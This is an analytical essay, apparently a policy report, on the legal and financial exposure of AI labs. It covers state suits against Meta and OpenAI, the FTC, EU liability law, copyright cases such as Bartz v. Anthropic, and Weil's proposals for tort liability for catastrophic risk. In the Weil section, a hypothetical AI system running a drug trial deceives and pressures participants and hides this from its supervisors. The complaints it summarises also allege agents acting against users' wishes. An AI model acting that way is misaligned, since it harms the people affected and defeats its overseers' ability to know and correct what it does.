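The discount grew with the maximum, so a headline figure in the trillions is a poor guide to what a company will pay. The discounted amounts were still in the billions of dollars.

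Meta has a strong basis for getting the $25 billion penalty reduced on appeal, according to legal experts cited in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026). Meta's lawyers argue that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements or suffered from them. But even the $3.45 billion limit that Meta itself proposed would be a large sum for one small state. Interest also runs at 15% a year, and New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal to take three or four years, which would add between $11 billion and $15 billion if the penalty survived in full.

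Companies have a strong reason to settle such cases early. Hendricks reports that Meta paid $459 million in the summer of 2026 to settle cases from 46 other states and two territories, an average of less than $10 million each. Those cases concerned the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained Facebook users' data. New Mexico's trial also covered Facebook's claims about content moderation, so the comparison is imperfect, but the extra claims alone are unlikely to explain a difference of more than two thousandfold.

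### The states' cases against OpenAI

In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general began investigating OpenAI, days after the company filed confidentially to go public. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that New York's subpoena demanded documents on advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, deep-learning models and internal policies. An attorney general can therefore compel a lab to hand over some records without offering anything in return. But a subpoena for documents does not give officials access to an unreleased model, and a consumer-protection investigation is poorly suited to finding catastrophic risks.

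Florida sued the same month, after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its models had repeatedly encouraged both people to seek real-world support and that it had cooperated with the police.

On 14 October, seven weeks after Meta settled, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, describes the suits as extending the states' scrutiny from social media to AI. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, whereas 42 attorneys general from both parties joined the 2023 litigation against Meta (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT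 Harms Teens*, 2026). The eight states filed separately but share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in their complaints, so another state could join with little extra work.

The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise. They point to the app's age rating of 12 or 13 and over and to an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. The harms they allege include suicide, violence, delusions, and dangerous medical and bad tax advice. They also mention agents that commit computer crimes or act against the user's wishes, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

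A state that sues this way avoids several problems a bereaved family faces. It doesn't have to show that ChatGPT is a product, or that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide. The speech defence is also weaker, because the state is challenging OpenAI's own statements about ChatGPT, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. Section 230 does not cover a company's own statements either.

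OpenAI might also be able to defend "trustworthy and reliable", a phrase the complaints attack, as the kind of vague praise that courts treat as ordinary salesmanship. It can argue that it disclosed the risks, because it publishes accounts of its models' failures. Its spokesman cited parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and said the company would work with states on policies for the whole industry.

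The eight states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that the states seek penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, ten times New Mexico's maximum, and want OpenAI to delete user data.

Some of the states also ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order could hurt OpenAI more than any likely fine, because it would slow the company's research while its rivals continued theirs. But a judge is less likely to grant this request than any of the others, because consumer-protection statutes let courts stop deceptive or unfair practices, and research on a model that nobody has bought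 is very different from either.

### What the Meta settlement suggests about the price

Meta's multistate settlement of 26 August 2026 is the best available guide to what the states might accept. Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion and as much as $17.1 billion (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children*, 2026) over ten years (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The blog post *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) gives a different figure, $16.7 billion, and some reports say $18 billion because they include a separate agreement with Texas (AEI, *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026). A federal judge approved the multistate deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly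 OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

Meta admitted no wrongdoing, but it agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers, a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., and age checks. Meta will withhold roughly $5 billion of the settlement until YouTube and TikTok adopt some of the same changes and each pay the states about $5.3 billion, according to Calvert (2026) in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General over Alleged Harms*. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a bounty that a company pays state officials to impose rules on its competitors, and found no precedent for it.

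TikTok then made a similar deal with Alabama, agreeing to pay $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. If OpenAI settled the same way, the states would have a financial reason to pursue Anthropic and Google next, neither of which was a defendant in the October suits.

In the settlement, Meta also granted access in exchange for an end to legal claims. An independent auditor, approved by both Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices, may question Meta's staff and examine its systems, raw data and internal documents. The auditor can take concerns directly to the committee, but its recommendations are mostly not binding and the states apparently have to keep its reports confidential (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). However, Meta agreed to this during a trial with $1.4 trillion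 theoretically at stake, and the auditor's job is to check that Meta keeps to the settlement. A lab offered protection before anyone has sued it has much less reason to agree.

Meta's settlement also left the claims of individuals and school districts unresolved, and Grimmelmann thinks it won't stop those suits from hurting the company.

The payment per resident gives a rough estimate of what OpenAI might pay. Minnesota's guaranteed share of $214 million and California's of $1.5 billion both come to a little under $40 per resident. At $40, the eight states that sued in October, with about 24 million people, would collect just under $1 billion. Adding Florida would raise the total to about $1.9 billion. If every state settled at that rate, OpenAI would pay nearly $14 billion.

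Several differences from Meta's case suggest a lower rate for OpenAI. Meta settled after years of litigation. It had already lost two cases that year, and a former leader of its child-safety work had testified at the trial a week before the settlement. Its platforms have had teenage users for much longer than ChatGPT has existed, and the states accused it of building features that kept millions of them scrolling compulsively. The worst harms in the ChatGPT complaints are rarer, and many ChatGPT users are adults who want help with work.

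Other differences favour the states. A death is more serious than lost sleep, and a chatbot maker cannot blame other users for the content, because its own model wrote the replies. Meta also settled the claims over teenagers as part of a wider effort to close old disputes, including the one over Cambridge Analytica.

Half of Meta's rate seems a fair central guess for the nine current state suits, which gives about $1 billion. This figure is based on one company's settlement, but it is more than three times the $300 million estimated for the pending private suits, and suits from a few more large states would raise it quickly. A shield against private tort claims would not reduce the liability to states.

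### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

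The FTC is unlikely to impose a large fine at first. Its basic statute generally doesn't allow fines for a first deceptive act, although the agency can fine a company for breaking a specific rule, such as the one on children's data. It more often negotiates an order, which can last 20 years and require regular outside assessments, and it can seek a fine if the company breaks that order. Facebook agreed to an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

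The FTC matters more to a deal that trades legal protection for government access than its likely fines alone would make it. Federal officials can offer leniency on federal claims without asking Congress or the states, and members of President Trump's task force recommended roughly this in November. But the FTC can already demand documents and testimony, and an FTC order could add years of outside checks. A lab might therefore value federal leniency mainly as a way to limit access it would otherwise have to give.

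### Exposure in Europe

An American safe harbor cannot bind foreign courts or regulators. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, and two European Union laws could matter much more.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, which American courts are still arguing over. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness. They can seek compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, and a company cannot use its terms of service to avoid liability.

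The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove a defect. If a lab refuses a court order to disclose relevant records, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. An American rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would instead favor the lab, so a lab presumed to have taken reasonable care in Ohio could still have to disprove a defect in Germany.

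European awards should still be smaller than American ones. National courts decide the amounts, they seldom award punitive damages, and many countries pay modest sums for grief. But the 1985 directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical products at about €70 million. The new directive removes that option, so a defect that injured thousands of users could cost far more than before.

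Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with $20 billion in revenue would face a maximum fine of $600 million, which is 600 times the most that California can seek for one violation of SB 53. For practices that the Act bans, such as harmful manipulation, the maximum is 7% of revenue, or $1.4 billion for the same lab.

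The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and a lab that refuses risks the 3% fine. European officials can therefore get access without offering protection from lawsuits. However, the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the Commission would probably struggle to use this power on a model that only the lab's own staff use.

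## How large is the copyright exposure?

Copyright is the largest theoretical liability that labs face, because an infringer can owe statutory damages on every work it copied and labs train on millions of works. In the biggest copyright case to settle so far, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, damages could have reached $72 billion, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion. The settlement is five times the $300 million estimated for the injury and death suits pending against OpenAI, and the case did not concern the safety of Anthropic's models.

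### A fixed sum for every work

The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024) lets a copyright owner choose between actual and statutory damages at any time before final judgment. Actual damages cover the owner's losses and any profit the infringer made from the work. Few authors could show how much of a chatbot's revenue came from one novel, so most would choose statutory damages, which a court sets between $750 and $30,000 per work. The maximum is $150,000 if the owner proves that the company infringed willfully, either knowingly or by recklessly ignoring the risk. The minimum is $200 if the company proves it had no reason to know it was infringing.

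A court could award between $1.5 million and $300 million for the 2,000 heating manuals that the hypothetical lab Alder copied, unless it found that Alder infringed innocently.

Samuelson and Wheatland note that American copyright law gives courts little guidance on where in that range an award should fall, and they call the United States an outlier for letting owners elect statutory damages at all. Sprigman (2024) collected actual awards and found that the most common was the $750 minimum and that more than half were below $6,000 per work. But nearly a fifth exceeded $30,000, and the $150,000 maximum was among the five most common amounts, so a lab cannot dismiss the maximum as merely theoretical.

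Two rules limit total statutory damages. A lab owes only one award per work, even if it copied the work for ten training runs. Owners can generally claim them only if they registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the copying began or within three months of publication. Most text on the internet doesn't meet this requirement.

### Why Anthropic paid $1.5 billion

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over pirated copies of their books. The company had saved more than 7 million pirated books to what it called a central library, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

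In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training Claude, Anthropic's model, on books was fair use, the exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* reports that he called the technology "spectacularly" transformative. But he did not extend that protection to the pirated copies that Anthropic allegedly kept as a permanent, general-purpose resource, including copies of books it had decided not to train on.

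Anthropic had therefore won the point that mattered most to its business, but it still faced a trial over its downloads. That was a bad issue to take to a jury, because knowledge raises the ceiling on statutory damages to $150,000 per work. A company can sincerely believe that training is fair use, but it will find it harder to claim that it didn't know it was downloading from a pirate library.

Alsup then certified a class, which allowed the three authors to sue on behalf of everyone whose books Anthropic had taken from two of the libraries. If each author had owned two books, they could have won at most $900,000 by themselves. A class covering 7 million books could in theory have won $1 trillion. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025) reports that Anthropic told the court it felt "inordinate pressure" to settle. Anthropic had asked an appeals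 court to review the class certification, but the request was still pending when the two sides agreed to settle in August 2025, with the trial due in December.

The pirate libraries catalogued their books, which also made the class easier to define. Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3, another pirated collection, largely because its records made the works and their owners too hard to identify. Someone bringing a class action over text scraped from millions of websites would have a similar problem.

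The trillion-dollar figure was too high because most of the 7 million files did not count as separate works in the class. Many were duplicates, and the class included only books that had a standard identifying number and whose owners had registered the copyright in time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the final list at 482,460 works, about 7% of the files.

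| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $200 (innocent infringement) | $96 million |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| About $3,100 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (willful maximum) | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. Some authors objected that this was too little, but Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, approved the deal on 20 July 2026. By April, owners had claimed 91% of the works and had opted out only 1,802. Deven Desai, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Bloomberg Law that since books cost about $20 each, Anthropic should have bought them. At that price, the whole list would have cost less than $10 million.

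Under the settlement, the authors gave up their claims against Anthropic over past copying of the listed books, but they can still sue over any of Claude's output and over anything the company has done since 25 August 2025.

### Is training itself legal?

Anthropic's exposure in *Bartz* would have been far larger if Alsup had ruled that training was infringement. Anthropic has told another court that it needed essentially all publicly available text to build a general-purpose model (PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026)). It also said that it trained Claude on song lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted items (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026)). If training were infringement and the owners of 1% of a billion works had registered them in time, minimum statutory damages would be $7.5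 billion, and the maximum for willful infringement would be $1.5 trillion.

Courts decide fair use by weighing four factors. The two that matter most here are the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Alsup and another San Francisco judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled within two days of each other in June 2025. Both found for the AI company on training, but they disagreed about market harm. Alsup rejected the argument that a model could hurt authors by producing a flood of new, non-infringing books that compete with theirs. Chhabria, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, thought that argument would often defeat a fair use defence, but he ruled for Meta because the authors had brought almost no evidence of such harm.

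IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) calls the *Kadrey* decision as much a roadmap for future plaintiffs as a win for Meta. Judge Chhabria also found that the plaintiffs had not shown a likely market for licensing books as training data, but IPWatchdog notes that copyright owners and AI developers have since signed several licensing deals. These deals make it easier for future plaintiffs to show that such a market exists.

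The two judges also treated piracy differently. Alsup judged Anthropic's downloading and storage of books separately from its training. Chhabria thought a court should consider the downloading in light of its purpose, which in Meta's case was training. Under Chhabria's approach, a lab that downloaded pirated books only to train on them could have a defence to the claim that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

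On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* that training an AI search tool on copied case summaries was not fair use. ROSS had copied the summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to build a rival product. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Rio Times, 2026) reports that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, which leaves open the main question for labs, whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use.

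*ROSS* still hurts AI developers in some cases. A model that answers legal questions after training on a legal publisher's summaries competes with that publisher much as ROSS did. But a general-purpose model has many other uses, and the decision does not bind the federal courts in California and New York, where the most important cases against labs are pending.

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its public share offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company told investors that the application of some copyright doctrines to AI training "has not been authoritatively resolved". Anthropic also said it believed in good faith that its conduct was fair use. That belief would help the company even if a court rejected the defence, because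 a company that honestly and reasonably thought its copying was legal is hard to call a willful infringer. Without a finding of willfulness, the most Anthropic could owe would fall from $150,000 per work to $30,000.

### The music publishers' suits

By September 2026 music companies had brought five suits against Anthropic (Hong's *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (2026)). Universal, Concord and ABKCO filed the first in October 2023 over 499 songs. They later learned from the *Bartz* case that Anthropic had allegedly used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download pirated books, but they could not add a piracy claim to their existing suit (Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026)). In January 2026 they filed a second suit covering more than 20,000 songs and seeking over $3 billion, which is the maximum damages for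 willful infringement of about 21,000 works. The publishers say they believe this suit will be among the largest non-class-action copyright cases ever filed in the US (Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*).

On 4 November a judge dismissed some of the claims in this second suit against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but said the publishers could amend their complaint and try again. Law360's headline, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*, is easy to misread because the defendants had sought to dismiss only part of the suit. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) explains that Anthropic challenged the claims over lyrics in Claude's replies and the removal of copyright notices, while Amodei challenged only the claim that he infringed directly. Neither motion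 challenged the claims that the company pirated the lyrics and trained on them, which could support the full $3 billion by themselves.

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued on 28 August 2026. Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Amodei and another co-founder, Benjamin Mann, of a "brazen campaign" of torrenting, scraping and downloading songs. The companies want up to $150,000 for each song, and Hong reports that thousands or tens of thousands of songs may be involved. They also argue that Claude produces new lyrics that compete with theirs (Claims Journal's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over Songs Used in AI Training* (2026)), the kind of market harm Chhabria wanted the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* to prove. Anthropic says the suit repeats allegations already before the courts and that *Bartz* established that training is fair use.

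People who infringe together share one award per work, so suing the founders does not multiply the damages, but it puts their own money at risk and gives them a personal reason to settle.

Sony and Warner Chappell also seek up to $25,000 for each time Anthropic removed a copyright notice from a song. If it did that once for each of 10,000 songs, the claim would be worth up to $250 million. In September, the Ninth Circuit weakened this kind of claim by upholding the dismissal of similar claims over an AI coding model. Its rulings bind the California courts hearing the music cases, and Anthropic promptly cited the decision in the first publishers' suit (PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026)).

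That first suit is small, but it could produce the next important ruling on training. Both sides have asked Judge Eumi Lee to decide fair use without a trial. At a hearing on 21 October she appeared open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Neither hearing is a sound basis for predicting her decision.

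The table applies three per-work award amounts to the claims against Anthropic whose size is known or can be roughly guessed. It uses an assumed total of 10,000 songs for Sony and Warner Chappell, and it includes every book whose owner opted out of *Bartz*, although only some of those owners have sued. It leaves out a suit by Round Hill Music.

| Claim | Works | At the *Bartz* price of $3,000 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
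|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, Concord and ABKCO, first suit | 499 | $1.5 million | $15 million | $75 million |
| The same publishers, second suit | 21,000 | $63 million | $630 million | $3.15 billion |
| BMG | 493 | $1.5 million | $15 million | $74 million |
| Sony and Warner Chappell | 10,000 | $30 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| Books outside the *Bartz* settlement | 1,802 | $5.4 million | $54 million | $270 million |
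| Total | 33,794 | $101 million | $1 billion | $5.1 billion |

The *Bartz* price is probably too low for these plaintiffs. Music publishers are rich enough to take a case to trial, and juries have treated songs as valuable. In 2019 a Virginia jury ordered the internet provider Cox to pay $1 billion over its customers' piracy of 10,017 songs, or nearly $100,000 each. An appeals court threw out that award in 2024 because it rested partly on a theory of liability that the court rejected. A fairer middle figure seems to be $30,000 per work. If Anthropic has an even chance of losing, a rough guess at its expected liability on these claims is $500 million. The suits share the same main questions, so Anthropic could easily pay almost nothing or several billion dollars.

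### The cases against OpenAI and Microsoft

In April 2025 a panel of federal judges sent a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, under the name *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The plaintiffs include novelists, The New York Times and other news publishers. The cases were still pending in November 2026 (Authors Alliance, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2026). The Times says it is owed billions of dollars but has not named an exact sum.

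The total for newspapers depends heavily on what counts as one work, which hardly matters for novels. The statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and a newspaper issue could be a compilation. Suppose a daily paper proves that OpenAI willfully copied ten years of issues, each with 100 articles. The maximum is about $550 million if each issue is one work, and about $55 billion if each article is. Courts in New York generally ask whether the owner published the items separately or together, and a paper that prints its articles together but also posts each one online can argue for either answer.

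The authors' claims are easier to price because the *Bartz* settlement can serve as a benchmark. If Stein certified a class of about the same size and OpenAI settled at the same rate, OpenAI would also pay about $1.5 billion. The comparison is reasonable because the authors allege that OpenAI, too, downloaded books from a pirate library, but OpenAI can hope that a New York court will take Chhabria's view of such downloads.

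Losing a model may be worse for any of these companies than having to pay copyright owners. A court can order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles that could be used to make more. A plaintiff could argue that this includes a model able to reproduce a book or a song. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to delete the pirated files but let it keep its models. A judge would probably hesitate to destroy a product that millions of people use, but the possibility gives the owners more leverage in negotiations.

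### A claim the government cannot easily waive

A state that wanted access to a lab's models could not offer relief from these suits, because copyright is federal law, which states cannot change. Federal agencies cannot offer it either, because the claims in *Bartz* belonged to authors and publishers, who gain nothing when officials inspect an unreleased model.

Congress could change copyright law for the future, but it would have more trouble ending the suits described here, which mostly concern copies that labs have already made. Copyright owners would argue that cancelling their existing claims took their property without compensation. Congress could still do it, since it has ended pending suits before, including many against gun makers in 2005. But publishers and record companies would fight it, and safety would be an odd reason to cancel their claims.

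None of the best-known safety-related proposals would protect labs from copyright suits. Ball's plan covers harm from customers' misuse of a model. The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, concerns mistakes that AI systems make when professionals such as doctors use them. California's SB 813, from the same year, concerned personal injury and property damage.

A lab that lets inspectors in might even be worse off in copyright suits. An inspector studying how the lab built a model could record where the training data came from, and publishers would want that record. Plaintiffs can already get a lot of evidence through the courts. In 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the news publishers suing it 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. A lab with something to hide about its data would therefore want any access agreement to keep inspectors away from its training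 records, or to stop copyright owners from using what the inspectors found.

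## How much of a catastrophe would a lab pay for?

A large lab could pay for most of the lawsuits and fines priced so far. A model that helped someone spread a deadly virus or shut down a country's power grid could do far more harm. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares such harm to Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States about $16 trillion. A lab that owed damages on the scale of the pandemic would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, and a larger judgment would take nothing more from its owners.

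Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything it owes. This leaves victims partly unpaid, and it also affects how the defendant behaves before any harm occurs. Shavell (1986) analyzed that effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

### Why the size of the harm stops mattering

Shavell's simplest example is a person with $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000. That person will treat the accident like one costing $30,000, because either would take everything they have. People and firms in this position may therefore take up activities that are not worth their risks. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. They may also spend too little on safety.

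Let x be what a company spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, L the loss if the accident happens, and y the company's assets. The best level of spending for society minimizes x + p(x)L. Suppose the company must pay whenever it causes an accident, cares only about its average return, and has assets smaller than the loss. It will then minimize x + p(x)y instead. L does not appear in that expression, so the company will spend the same amount on precautions whether the accident would cost $1 trillion or $5 trillion.

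If a lab worth $965 billion had a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion in harm, the expected cost to society would be $5 billion a year. The shareholders could lose at most $965 billion, so their expected loss would be just under $1 billion a year, and other people would bear the remaining $4 billion. A safety measure that halved the risk would be worth $2.5 billion a year to society but only about $480 million to the shareholders. If it cost $1 billion a year, the threat of damages would not give them enough reason to pay for it.

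### What immunity from the largest claims is worth

Immunity from such claims could save the shareholders that $1 billion a year only if the disaster would otherwise leave the lab unharmed. But customers would leave, and governments might ban the lab's models or take them over. Shareholders would bear those losses even if nobody could sue, so immunity protects only the value that remains. The table shows how quickly these losses reduce the value of immunity.

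| Share of the lab's value lost even with immunity | Value left for claimants to take | Most that immunity is worth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $965 billion | $965 million |
| 50% | $483 billion | $483 million |
| 80% | $193 billion | $193 million |
| 95% | $48 billion | $48 million |

An 80% loss seems, if anything, too low an estimate for a $5 trillion disaster, so the lab should value immunity from liability for one at less than $200 million a year. The chance that plaintiffs would fail to prove their case lowers that figure further.

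The 0.1% chance is only an illustration, and the value of immunity rises in proportion to that chance. Some lab leaders believe the danger is much greater: Friedman reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. But such estimates are mostly about human extinction or a permanent loss of control, and immunity would be worth nothing after either because no court would be hearing claims.

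A lab has more to gain from protection against disasters it could survive than against larger ones. A 1% yearly chance of causing $50 billion in harm adds $500 million a year to the expected damages of a lab worth $965 billion, because the lab could pay the full $50 billion. If the $5 trillion disaster would destroy 80% of the lab's value anyway, immunity from the smaller disaster would be worth more than twice as much as immunity from the larger one. So if officials offer a lab protection against catastrophe in return for access, the lab may value that protection mainly for $50 billion disasters rather than $5 trillion ones.

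### When proof of carelessness helps

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. A company that takes enough care owes nothing under negligence and keeps all its assets, whereas under strict liability the same care only makes losing them less likely. Ramakrishnan uses this to argue against strict liability for AI. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three levels of precaution. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

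| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to society | Lab's expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Comprehensive precautions are best for society, at a total cost of $400 million including the remaining expected harm. Under strict liability, basic precautions are cheapest for the lab, at a total of $60 million, compared with $75 million for advanced precautions and $205 million for comprehensive ones. If courts instead apply negligence and regard advanced precautions as reasonable care, a lab that adopts them pays $50 million and owes no damages, so it chooses them over basic ones.

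A negligence rule helps only if the required care costs less than the lab stands to lose. In the example, if courts accepted only comprehensive precautions, the lab would have to spend $200 million to avoid a total cost of $60 million, so it would stay with basic precautions and risk bankruptcy. A safe harbor that excuses a lab for meeting a standard has the same limit.

Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a lab's top lawyer can tell the other executives that better testing might save the company after a disaster. The lawyer can't make that argument under strict liability, and decisions may then fall to people who worry less about the risk.

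### Weil's plan to charge for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks courts can make labs pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. He notes that labs and their customers share the benefits of a model while strangers bear part of the risk. Economists often recommend a tax in such cases, and a tax suits carbon dioxide because a ton does the same damage whoever emits it. A model's danger is harder to measure in advance, but injuries from AI should often be traceable to a particular system, so Weil would charge the developer after an injury.

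Weil would also make the developer pay whether or not it was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares building frontier models with blasting rock or keeping a pet tiger, activities for which courts already impose strict liability. In a negligence case over a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip justified driving a large SUV. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow about AI, asking whether a lab ran the usual tests but not whether it should have released the model. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so a lab could run every usual test and still release a dangerous one.

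Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that strict liability alone would not solve most of the problem, because most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes adding punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

He gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial. It has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

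Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive award, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm that the lab's conduct could be expected to cause. Each participant's share of CT is 1%. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1, and if they would reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP over all the compensable injuries. The award is $20 million if EP equals EA, and $10 million if EP is half of EA.

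Without this link, a lab might concentrate on preventing small, embarrassing failures that have little to do with catastrophe. A supporter of the formula concedes, in the discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that liability could give labs a strong incentive to eliminate warning signs without doing much about the underlying danger. The formula reduces this incentive but cannot remove it, because a lab that prevented every small failure would never face a punitive award.

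### Objections to the plan

*Existing law.* Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few plaintiffs could prove against a lab. Weil replies that state courts made this rule and can change it, as can legislatures. The constitutional limit on punitive damages is a bigger obstacle because no state can change it. The US Supreme Court usually allows punitive damages of up to nine times the compensation, and the award in the drug trial is 200 times. At nine times, the $2 billion would shrink to $90 million. Weil notes that some precedents support higher ratios.

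A legislature would probably have to impose strict liability for AI, because existing doctrine makes it hard for courts to do so. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have usually applied strict liability to people who carry out a dangerous activity, not to those who sell them the means, and that courts consider how common the activity is. As more companies build powerful models, it will become harder to call building them unusual.

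Even without strict liability, Ramakrishnan thinks a court could find that releasing a model was careless if the remaining danger was too great. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a supporting precedent from 1932, in which a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the tug had no working radio, although most tugs had none either. A court could likewise hold a lab liable if it ran only the industry's usual tests. But a radio was cheap and everyone knew how to install one. A plaintiff who argues that a lab should have delayed a valuable model for six months is asking a jury to second-guess a much larger decision, and Weil has good reason to doubt that courts would often allow it.

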